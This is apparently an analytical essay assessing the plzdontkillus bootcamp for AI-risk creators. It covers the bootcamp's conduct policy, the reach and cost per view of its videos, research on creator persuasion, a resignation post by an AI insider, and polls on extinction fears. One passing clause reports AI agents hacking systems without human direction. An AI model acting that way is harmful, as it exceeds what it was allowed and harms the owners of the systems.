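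But the same protest also offers some evidence against CJ. It was the Stop the AI Race march on 11 July, which went from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's. It demanded only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing development of frontier models, the most advanced ones, if every other major company in the world credibly does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote that he came because he admired how precise this demand was, and that he would not have joined a march about the "diffuse concept" of AI being bad. Sloan is only one person, and he follows technology closely, so he is hardly typical of Becca's friends. Still, a campaign can be political without a villain if it asks for something definite, and this demand lets executives agree without having to pause first.

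plzdontkillus had neither a villain nor a demand. Aella hoped viewers would ring their representatives, but a fellow who wanted to suggest this had no particular bill or pledge from the project to name. That seems a more fixable weakness than the one CJ described, and fixing it would not require the organisers to take a side between left and right. It would, however, have meant giving the fellows a line to deliver, which is what they had been trying so hard to avoid.

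### Conduct and safeguarding

The bootcamp had no human resources department and relied on an unpublished conduct policy. Fernandez, who wrote the policy, said it discouraged relationships between people with unequal power. When the reporter asked who enforced it, Fernandez mentioned a community health lead but did not give a name.

Fernandez was publicly dating a fellow. He told Transformer that the relationship began before the programme, and that the policy banned new romantic relationships with fellows during the programme but only required existing ones to be disclosed. Many employers have a similar rule, but Fernandez wrote this one, helped choose the fellows and ran the programme, so a fellow with a complaint about him would have needed someone independent to take it to. It is not public whether the community health lead was independent of him.

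On a Saturday night in July, the campus hosted a party where guests volunteered for unpleasant or painful experiences, including waterboarding. The two people who offered the waterboarding were not fellows. A third person stepped in to help run it safely, the participants had all queued for it, and nobody was hurt. Fernandez said the organisers learned of it only afterwards. If so, they did not know about a dangerous activity at the place where they were housing nearly 60 people, some of them teenagers or not much older.

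However, every fellow the reporter asked, more than a dozen in all, described the month as an unusually good time. A couple had expected to dislike the others or find them strange, and were pleasantly surprised. Camden said that many of the people there would never have met in any other setting. Gazetteer SF had asked in May whether anyone would want Aella and Fernandez as "wardens" for 30 days, but these fellows evidently didn't mind. The reporter asked about a fifth of the group or slightly more, and people who are still friends with their hosts may keep some complaints to themselves, but if the fellows had been very unhappy, at least one would probably have said so.

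One fellow said that many of the others planned to stay in the Bay Area after the summer, and that a few were talking about setting up group houses for creators. Staying would make it easier to keep learning about AI and to get work with AI safety groups. But they would also be living among the people whose way of talking Aella had wanted outsiders to replace, and after a year or two, a fashion creator from somewhere else might start to sound like them.

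## What the July videos reached and what they cost

The most successful video about AI that Transformer reported from the bootcamp was a TikTok by the science communicator Avisha NessAiver, which corrected false claims about how much water data centres use. It got more than 6 million views and over 800,000 likes, and he followed it with another that added some nuance. The first video drew more views than two of ControlAI's sponsored videos combined, which had 1.6 million and 1.8 million views according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

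Transformer compared the clip with an influential Substack essay on the same subject by Andy Masley, which is about as long as a novella and got 452 likes. Comparing likes favors TikTok, because a viewer can like a clip in a moment, while someone who likes Masley's essay may have spent an evening reading it. Still, the clip must have reached many people who would never have opened the essay. It also got about 13 likes for every 100 views, so plenty of viewers enjoyed it.

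The most-viewed video on the project's own feed, "the perfect bestie", had nothing to do with AI. In it, a young woman runs towards her best friend, who is ready to hug her whatever she has done, until she says she has texted her ex-boyfriend. In another of the most-viewed videos, a fellow tries to make salt from his tears. If the feed included NessAiver's clip, which passed 6 million views, "the perfect bestie" must have had even more, and the two together had more than 12 million.

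Most fellows never went viral. That is normal for short-form video, and unsurprising for a month of daily posting by a group with many first-timers.

### Whether the water video should count

NessAiver's clip did not warn about extinction. It may even have helped AI companies by giving people who opposed data centres over their water use one less reason to oppose them.

In the essay he posted as ratorthodox, Fernandez measured reach by the political will that viewers add, so a correction about water may have very little reach by his measure, even though 6 million people watched it. The clip does better on care, his other axis. He had expected the bootcamp to gain viewers partly by giving up some care, but its biggest reported success about AI was a fact-check. One clip doesn't show how often that happens, though it does suggest that he was too pessimistic about accurate videos.

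The water video may also help later. Viewers who have seen NessAiver rebut a false criticism of AI have some reason to believe him if he says a more serious one is true. Campaigners who only share bad news about AI don't earn that trust. The video would only help in this way if NessAiver went on to give the warning and the feed showed it to many of the same people. He was also skilled enough to have made the video at home, so it is unclear how much of its success is due to the project.

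It seems fair to count the clip as evidence that a fellow could get millions of people to watch something accurate about AI, but to leave it out of any total of people who heard that AI might kill them.

Avalon Warren's post about the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach is closer to what the organisers wanted, but Transformer gave no view count for it. She already had her 1.3 million followers before July, so the project's gain may be a change in what they hear from her.

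### Views per dollar

keltan gave Transformer a more measurable hope. He wanted the project's views per dollar to be better, "in the end", than if it had simply paid for advertising.

Checking this would require knowing what the project spent, how many views its videos got in total, and what share of those views went to videos about AI. Transformer's account includes none of these figures. The $800,000 that Winsome Marketing reported was a fundraising goal, so actual spending could have been quite different.

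As a rough estimate, if the organisers spent the full $800,000 and 60 fellows each posted one video a day for all 31 days, the bootcamp would have cost about $13,300 per fellow, or $430 for each of the 1,860 videos.

*The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (Singh, 2025), a funding proposal from the co-founder of the Frame Fellowship, put traditional advertising at $10 to $30 per thousand views and short-form creators' fees at $2 to $5. Singh was asking for money to pay creators, so he had a reason to make them look cheap. A price between those two ranges, $5 to $10, is a reasonable assumption for short videos.

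| Price per thousand views | Views that $800,000 would buy | Average each of 1,860 videos needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 400 million | 215,000 |
| $5 | 160 million | 86,000 |
| $10 | 80 million | 43,000 |
| $30 | 27 million | 14,000 |

If the two biggest hits had 12 million views between them and nobody watched the other videos, the cost would be about $67 per thousand views, higher than any price in the table. But the other videos obviously had some viewers. Frame's fellows averaged about 27,000 views per piece, and if the plzdontkillus videos did the same, they got roughly 50 million views at $16 per thousand. That would be less than the price of expensive advertising but more than the price of the cheaper kind. The true average could easily be lower, since Frame had admitted experienced creators and asked for fewer pieces, or higher, since two hits on this scale would raise it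 considerably.

plzdontkillus compares less well with advertising when only views of videos about AI are counted. An advertisement carries the buyer's message in every view, but not all of the bootcamp's videos were about AI. If a quarter of those 50 million views went to videos that were, the cost was about $64 per thousand of these views. If the organisers spent only the roughly $480,000 they had by spring, the cost per thousand falls to just under $10 for all views and $38 for those about AI.

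Some creators had already reached viewers for much less. Trazzi, who later joined Frame's first round, reported about 2.4 million views in two weeks of August and September 2025, split evenly between YouTube and TikTok. A grant paid him $2,000 a week to post short clips about AI safety, or about $1.70 per thousand views. He mostly cut up other people's interviews, which is quicker than making something new, and the figure excludes his earlier unpaid weeks of work on the channel.

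Singh's proposal would have paid for views more directly. He wanted to pay 100 creators $100 to $400 a video, depending on how many people had watched it after a week, and to check each script or clip for accuracy before it went out. He projected that $55,000 would produce about 275 videos, all on AI safety, and 11 to 14 million views, at $4 to $5 per thousand views. Ten creators had already made more than 15 videos for him, with over a million views in total.

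On July's views alone, plzdontkillus probably did worse than it would have by buying attention for videos about AI. But keltan said "in the end", and a creator who has come to care about AI may keep posting without being paid, while an advertiser has to keep paying. If Warren posts about AI 20 times over the next year and each post reaches a tenth of her followers, she will get 2.6 million views. If the project caused all of them, her place cost about $5 per thousand views. Only a few fellows had audiences close to the size of hers, so the whole project would do as well only if some of the beginners became very popular and kept talking about AI.

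### Minutes instead of views

Views are a poor unit for comparing a 15-second clip with a long film, as the figures for AI in Context show. The channel, whose makers also mentored at plzdontkillus, belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that tackle large global problems. Its first long film, in 2025, told the story of the *AI 2027* scenario. Its next was about the episode in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". By that December, 80,000 Hours had these results:

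| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per thousand views | $18 | $64 |
| Cost per hour watched | 11 cents | about 40 cents |

These films look expensive on keltan's measure. The second cost as much per thousand views as plzdontkillus would have on the more pessimistic guess above. But the average view of each film lasted more than nine minutes. If the average plzdontkillus view lasted 15 seconds, 50 million views would total about 208,000 hours, at a cost of nearly $4 an hour. At that view length, the bootcamp would have needed about 1.7 billion views to match the first film's 11 cents an hour.

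Viewers may have watched many of the clips for less than fifteen seconds before swiping away. Trazzi's most popular TikTok, taken from an interview with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had 1.4 million views, and 15.5% of viewers watched to the end. About 11,000 people, fewer than 1 in 100, then followed him.

AI in Context is a hard standard to hold anyone to. Its team had expected the first film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. A newsletter with 500,000 recipients helped the film, as did a scenario that had already done unusually well for other channels, including the BBC's. Each film took 9 to 11 weeks and about 450 hours of staff time, so a flop would have wasted a good part of a year's work. Fellows at Lighthaven took less of a risk with each video, because they could try something else the next day if one flopped.

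80,000 Hours also doesn't know what its 1.8 million hours achieved. It guessed that an hour of video was worth between a third and one three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website. It had no good data on who was watching or whether they did anything differently afterwards, and it wasn't sure what to ask them to do.

### Weighting the audience and the message

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put very different channels on one scale. Chen was about to start the Frame Fellowship with Singh, so he had an interest in the subject. They began with the minutes people actually spent watching, then multiplied by three weights:

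- Audience: an average person counts as 1, and the number rises for viewers with more influence, money or talent.
- Fidelity: how well the video gets an important idea across, with Robert Miles's videos as the reference at 1. If you would give up ten minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, it scores 0.1.
- Message: how closely the message matches what you most want people to hear, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

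They divided the result by the net cost, which included the value of unpaid time and subtracted the channel's income from advertising and sponsors. Good AI safety channels got 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. YouTube advertising got about 8 minutes per dollar before weighting. The best results came from channels that earned money and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Short videos and long podcasts did worse.

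In this invented example, a short clip gets ten times the views of a long video but less than 4% of its score. A ten-minute explainer gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, which makes about 333,000 minutes. If its three weights multiply to 2, it scores 667,000. A 30-second clip gets a million views and people watch half of it, which makes 250,000 minutes. At the overall weight of 0.1 that Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikToks, the clip scores 25,000.

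Trazzi objected strongly, saying that the published estimate of viewing time on his TikTok channel was too low by a factor of ten and that the true total was about 4.15 million minutes. At the $26,000 Abramovitch thought Trazzi's time had cost, that is 160 minutes per dollar before weighting. Trazzi also disputed the weights, since most of the viewing came from clips more than a minute long, 61% of his audience was over 35, and a third of it was in the United States. His own weights multiplied to about 1. The channel therefore scores 16 with Abramovitch's weights and 160 with Trazzi's, enough to change it from a poor use of money to a good one. The method makes people state their assumptions, but its results depend mostly on those assumptions.

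They also disagreed about whether to multiply by minutes watched. Abramovitch asked when anyone had last taken action because of a video under a minute long. Another commenter thought that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first, in which case multiplying by minutes undervalues short clips. Drew Spartz thought short videos were relatively good at introducing people to a subject but relatively bad at getting them to act. As evidence, he cited advertisers, who pay more per view for podcasts than for long YouTube videos, and least for short ones.

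The audience weight would count most against plzdontkillus, and it also suits the project least. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone thought of Miles first. Nearly all of them were people he had met at Mox or at a local social event, and three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, against 2 for Trazzi's TikTok viewers. That makes sense for recruiting researchers, but Aella wanted voters to ring their representatives, and make-up fans have the same vote as engineers.

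Reaching people who don't already watch this material should arguably earn extra credit too. Trazzi pointed out that people who follow one AI safety channel tend to follow the others, so five videos on the same scenario may mostly reach the same people. Warren's followers are much less likely to have heard it before. Trazzi proposed adding a factor for work that fills a gap, which would give a fashion creator's clip back some of the credit it loses for being short.

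Trazzi also wanted to count what viewers did. In May 2025, the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video devoted to asking viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's online tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views at the time of the count, or at least one email for every 40 views. A film by Rational Animations and ControlAI had about 18 times as many views, but Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it had produced far fewer emails. If that is right, what a video asks viewers to do can matter more than how many people see it, and plzdontkillus left the choice of what to ask entirely to its fellows.

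### After July

When Transformer published its account in early August, the organisers had not yet fully reviewed the month, but their website already had an "apply for next time" button. Fernandez had left open whether a second round would be worth running, so the button looks a little premature, though collecting names costs almost nothing and doesn't commit anyone to a second round.

A basic review would not be hard. The daily rule means there should be a dated list of nearly every video, and the view counts are mostly public. If the clips average half a minute, one person could watch all 1,860 in about 16 hours and note which were about AI, which gave the extinction warning, and which asked viewers to do something. The organisers would only have to add what they spent.

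In early August it was too soon to check keltan's claim that the month had found talented people and got them working on AI risk. It was not yet clear what work the fellows would find or whether they would keep posting. The most useful measure would be how many of them still talked about AI risk a year later to people who had followed them for something else, compared with how many had done so before the bootcamp.

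## Whether creators change minds about AI risk

A view count shows only that a video started playing. Aella wanted viewers to call their representatives, and before doing that a viewer has to remember the video and either change her mind because of it or start to care more about something she already believed. People drop out at every step. If, for example, a million people see a clip, one in ten remembers it a week later, one in twenty of those changes her mind, and one in fifty of those calls Congress, the clip produces 100 calls.

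Those proportions are invented, and nobody has published real ones for plzdontkillus. But researchers have measured some of the steps for other creators and tested how warnings about extinction affect people's opinions.

### Paying people to follow creators

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment, which took place during the 2024 American election campaign. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. They encouraged most of them to follow five new creators between August and December, using software to match the creators to each person's tastes.

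The creators came from three pools of 20. The first pool mostly posted about topics such as food, fashion, art and celebrities, and occasionally explained a policy issue from a mildly progressive angle. The second consisted of progressive political commentators. The third almost never mentioned politics, which let the researchers separate the effect of political videos from the effect of spending more time on social media. The remaining participants got no recommendations. Some received texts and emails every two weeks making similar progressive points, and the rest received nothing.

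Getting people to watch required paying them. Some participants received only the recommendations, some also got $1 for each account they followed, and some could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. The main results cover the people offered quizzes, roughly 360 for each pool, because they watched by far the most. They saw an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

They also remembered some of what they saw. When the researchers asked about the creators' content without offering a reward, people in the quiz groups got nearly half the questions right, against 8% in the control group. So they had missed or forgotten a good deal, even though they'd had $180 at stake over the autumn.

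By election time, people who followed either kind of progressive creator held policy views about a tenth of a standard deviation to the left of those who followed non-political creators. A shift of that size would move someone in the middle of the American political spectrum past about 4 in every 100 people. Part of the gap arose because the non-political group moved to the right. The researchers think this happened because that group was using social media more at a time when conservative posts were doing well.

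The result was clearer on a more practical measure, in which participants chose in January between liberal and conservative causes to receive donations. Following progressive creators shifted these choices towards the liberal causes by about 10 percentage points, compared with both the non-political group and the people who had received nothing. Chmel and colleagues note that effects of this size, though modest, exceed those of typical campaign outreach.

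### Creators who rarely mention politics

plzdontkillus bets on people like the first pool, whose followers come for something else. About 20% of those creators' videos touched on politics, compared with 77% of the commentators' videos, and they posted less often too. Over the course of the experiment, that works out at around 23 political videos each, against 148. Yet the two pools moved policy views by about the same amount, so each political video from a food or fashion creator seems to have done roughly six times as much. Participants also rated these creators as more informative and trustworthy, and persuasion was strongest among people who felt most connected to the creators they followed.

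This is the best evidence for having a make-up artist talk about AI, but it comes from a programme that ran quite differently. The mostly non-political creators were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make about ten videos over a year on climate, health, democracy or the economy. They chose the issue and used their own voice, but the initiative supplied information, checked the facts and gave feedback on each video. That is closer to Singh's proposal to pay creators for vetted videos on AI safety than to the bootcamp's month of posting anything at all. Half the fellows in the pool had at least 347,000 followers, whereas many people at Lighthaven were beginners.

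Two of the paper's authors helped run the initiative and so had a stake in the outcome. They contributed to the design, but only the academics collected and analysed the data.

Followers do not always welcome a change of subject. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York, which found that long-time commenters on Instagram influencers' posts pulled away when those influencers suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began. Avalon Warren took a similar risk with her post about an AI security breach. The initiative's creators probably avoided most of this reaction by mixing in only an occasional policy video, which is roughly what Luc Brinkman advised at the bootcamp.

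### Persuasion without action

The experiment's results are much less encouraging for Aella on phone calls. Following progressive creators had no detectable effect on whether people registered, voted, attended protests or took part in politics in various other ways, even though some of the initiative's videos had explicitly encouraged viewers to vote. The researchers could check this against voter records for some participants, so the result does not rest only on self-reports.

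Turnout in 2024 was the second highest since the 1960s, and many of the people a video might have persuaded to vote were going to vote anyway. Hardly anyone calls Congress about AI, so the number of callers has plenty of room to rise. The finding is still a bad sign for a project that hoped changing people's opinions would lead them to act without much further help.

### From four months to fifteen seconds

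People in the quiz groups watched between 55 and 75 videos from their five creators. If about a fifth of the videos they saw from the mostly non-political pool were political, they saw 11 to 15 political videos, typically just under a minute long, from creators they had come to know. All this viewing moved their opinions by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

A clip from plzdontkillus usually reaches someone who has never seen the fellow before, and it may last only 15 seconds. One such clip probably has a far smaller effect, quite possibly none. A month may not be long enough either, since Chmel and colleagues mention another field experiment, a month-long one on college students, that found no change in attitudes.

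The experiment may understate how much fellows who build a following can persuade their fans over a year, because people who choose a creator for themselves are likely to grow more attached to her than people whom a researcher pays to watch. Total views are therefore a poor guide to persuasion, since ten thousand people who watch a fellow every week could matter more than a million who see her once.

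### What a warning about extinction does

Progressive creators were talking about prices, health care and elections, which their viewers already had opinions about, but extinction is a less familiar subject. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested messages about it in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of harm today, or as a benefit.

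The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which worried participants more throughout. This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract ordinary readers from present harms, contrary to what critics of the AI safety movement often say. Hoes is unlikely to have designed the study to flatter people who warn of extinction, since she called that warning "sci-fi doom" in a post quoted in the LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

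Merve Hickok's complaint that safety has drawn policymakers' attention away from civil rights is about institutions, so these experiments on readers don't address it. A reader can worry about two problems at once more easily than an institution can attend to both. A Senate committee has limited time for hearings, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two problems.

A headline is a fairly good stand-in for a short clip, since both are brief and come from someone the reader doesn't know. But survey participants read what the researchers give them, while people on TikTok can swipe away. The participants also answered the questions in the same sitting, so the result shows that a short warning can change an answer a few minutes later, but it is little evidence of whether the change lasts until the following week. It also doesn't settle Fernandez's worry that a flood of mediocre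 arguments would put people off, because participants read a few headlines rather than watching months of bad videos.

The organisers could test the bootcamp's videos directly, at little cost, by adapting the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). In that study, researchers surveyed people about AI, gave them a packet of articles to read, and surveyed them again. One of the packets stressed severe, large-scale dangers. The organisers could replace the packets with a fellow's clip about extinction, the same words read by an AI researcher, the same words as plain text, and an unrelated clip for comparison. Comparing the results for the fellow and the researcher would show how much the messenger matters, and surveying everyone again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

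### One post in September

Two months after the bootcamp opened, a warning about AI risk from outside the program reached an enormous audience. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, *Fortune*).

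By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forlini (2026), also in *Fortune*, put the figure at over 150 million on 10 September. That is about three times the rough guess of 50 million for everything the fellows posted in July. X counts a view every time a post appears on a screen, even for the same person, so fewer people saw it, and many of them will have scrolled past. But newspapers and broadcasters also covered the story. Within days, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that he thought there was more than a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, and his statement spread too.

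Coxon's message was not new, as Lichtenberg pointed out, and an insider had resigned over it before. Mrinank Sharma, who led AI safety research at Anthropic, had warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". The letter drew more than 7 million views, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. Coxon got at least 20 times as many. His claim was blunter, since Sharma had written about several crises. The timing may also have helped, because AI agents that hacked systems without human direction were already in the news, and luck probably played some part.

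Creators then told their own audiences what to make of Coxon's story. Kat Tenbarge, a journalist who writes the newsletter Spitfire News, shared a sceptical thread on Instagram and got many messages from followers who were anxious about the insider's warning. They trusted her, and she told them not to panic. This gives some support to keltan's hope of having well-known friends to call on, because such people can influence how their followers react when a story like this breaks.

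### What the polls can show

Several surveys form a rough series for checking whether all this changed anyone's opinion. YouGov (2023) asked about extinction three years before the post. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a Yahoo News survey from the autumn before it, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a poll from the weeks after. The series also includes the surveys by Jain and Quinnipiac.

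| When | What people said about AI | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | They were concerned that it would end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| October 2025 | It was likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| May and June 2026 | It was likely to drive humanity extinct (registered voters) | 27% | Jain |
| Reported 16 September 2026 | They feared it could end humanity | 63% | Common Dreams |
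| Published 30 September 2026 | They were concerned that it could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The poll questions differ too much for the figures to be compared directly. A person can be concerned about something she thinks unlikely, and can see a risk without expecting the worst. The last three rows alone might suggest that Coxon nearly tripled the number of believers, but the figure had apparently halved between October and June, when nothing obvious had happened to reassure people. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which seems to describe the same poll as Common Dreams, says that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk", a much weaker claim than expecting extinction.

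Even small changes in wording can affect poll results. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the figure for AI alone, but it is lower than the 46% found for AI in 2023.

Quinnipiac repeated one question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought it would, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did. The most widely seen warning about AI in years came out between the two polls, with no apparent effect on the answer. But the question was about daily life, and someone could become more afraid of extinction while still finding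 a chatbot useful.

Public opinion of AI was worsening well before Coxon resigned. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. A pollster who found more worry in late September would therefore have to estimate how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

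By that point, majorities also supported much of what AI safety groups were asking for. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

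The most informative poll would repeat Jain's question about priorities. If the share of voters who put AI near the top jumped in the autumn, Coxon changed voters' priorities, which years of explanation had not done.

### Tenbarge's objection

Tenbarge (2026) argued in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* on 12 September that apocalyptic claims are a familiar way for the AI industry to build "market hype" and steer regulation. In her view, they also terrorise the public while companies continue to cause pollution, fake nude images and disinformation. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, has made a similar case since at least 2023, when he wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that AI companies had an interest in frightening people about their products.

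She also questioned how much of an insider Coxon was, citing a report that he had spent only about six weeks at Anthropic, or a few months at most. Coxon said he had done three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both accounts can be true if he spent most of that time at OpenAI.

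Coxon replied to the charge of hype by saying he had nothing to gain from it. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so a higher valuation would no longer make him richer. That is a strong answer about his motives, but it doesn't refute Tenbarge's argument. Even an honest warning that a product could overpower humanity implies that the product is impressive, which can help the industry.

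If warnings about AI risk are marketing, they are not working on the public. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who believe a product might kill them also tend to want rules for it. Investors may react differently, and they may be the audience that matters for hype. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that readers frightened by such warnings still worry about AI's present harms.

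Tenbarge's point about fear is harder to answer. Her followers were upset, and Forlini, who did not dismiss the danger, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about it. SmarterArticles described someone reading the news, perhaps mentioning it to whoever was in the room, and opening a chatbot within the hour to draft an email. A fellow who says everyone might die and ends the clip there leaves viewers in the same position, with even less information.

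### Did the warning lack charismatic messengers?

Aella's premise was that the people who understood the danger were bad at explaining it. Coxon seems to be a counterexample. He reached his audience in writing, so his looks, voice and timing mattered little. People apparently listened because he had worked on the technology and had given something up to warn about it. If this kind of credibility was missing, which a month at Lighthaven can't provide, AI safety groups might do better to help employees who want to speak out than to train creators who post about topics like fashion.

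However, one success is weak evidence for that. People remember Coxon because his post spread, just as they remember the few clips that go viral. Sharma's letter was also an alarming statement from a senior insider, but it reached a small fraction of the audience. An employee can resign from a company only once, while a creator can return to the subject every week, and the 2024 experiment suggests that repetition from a familiar person is what changes opinions.

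The two approaches may also depend on each other. By September, some of the people who shared Coxon's post had probably already seen videos about AI risk and found him easier to believe because of them. Others must have heard the warning from him first and may now pay more attention when a creator brings it up. No poll can separate these effects, and the view counts don't show how many followers of a creator such as Warren saw the post.

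The autumn's polls raise another problem for the premise, because most Americans already shared the concern and wanted rules. The remaining task was to get them to act. Better messengers could still help with that, since the extinction messages that did poorly in Seismic's test were written, with nobody likeable delivering them. But the creators of 2024 had no measurable effect on action, even though they had changed some minds.

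The most hopeful exception is the Siliconversations video, which drew at least one email to a politician for every 40 views. Its viewers had probably come to hear about AI, so a make-up creator's audience might respond at a much lower rate. At a tenth of that rate, a clip with a million views would still produce 2,500 emails.
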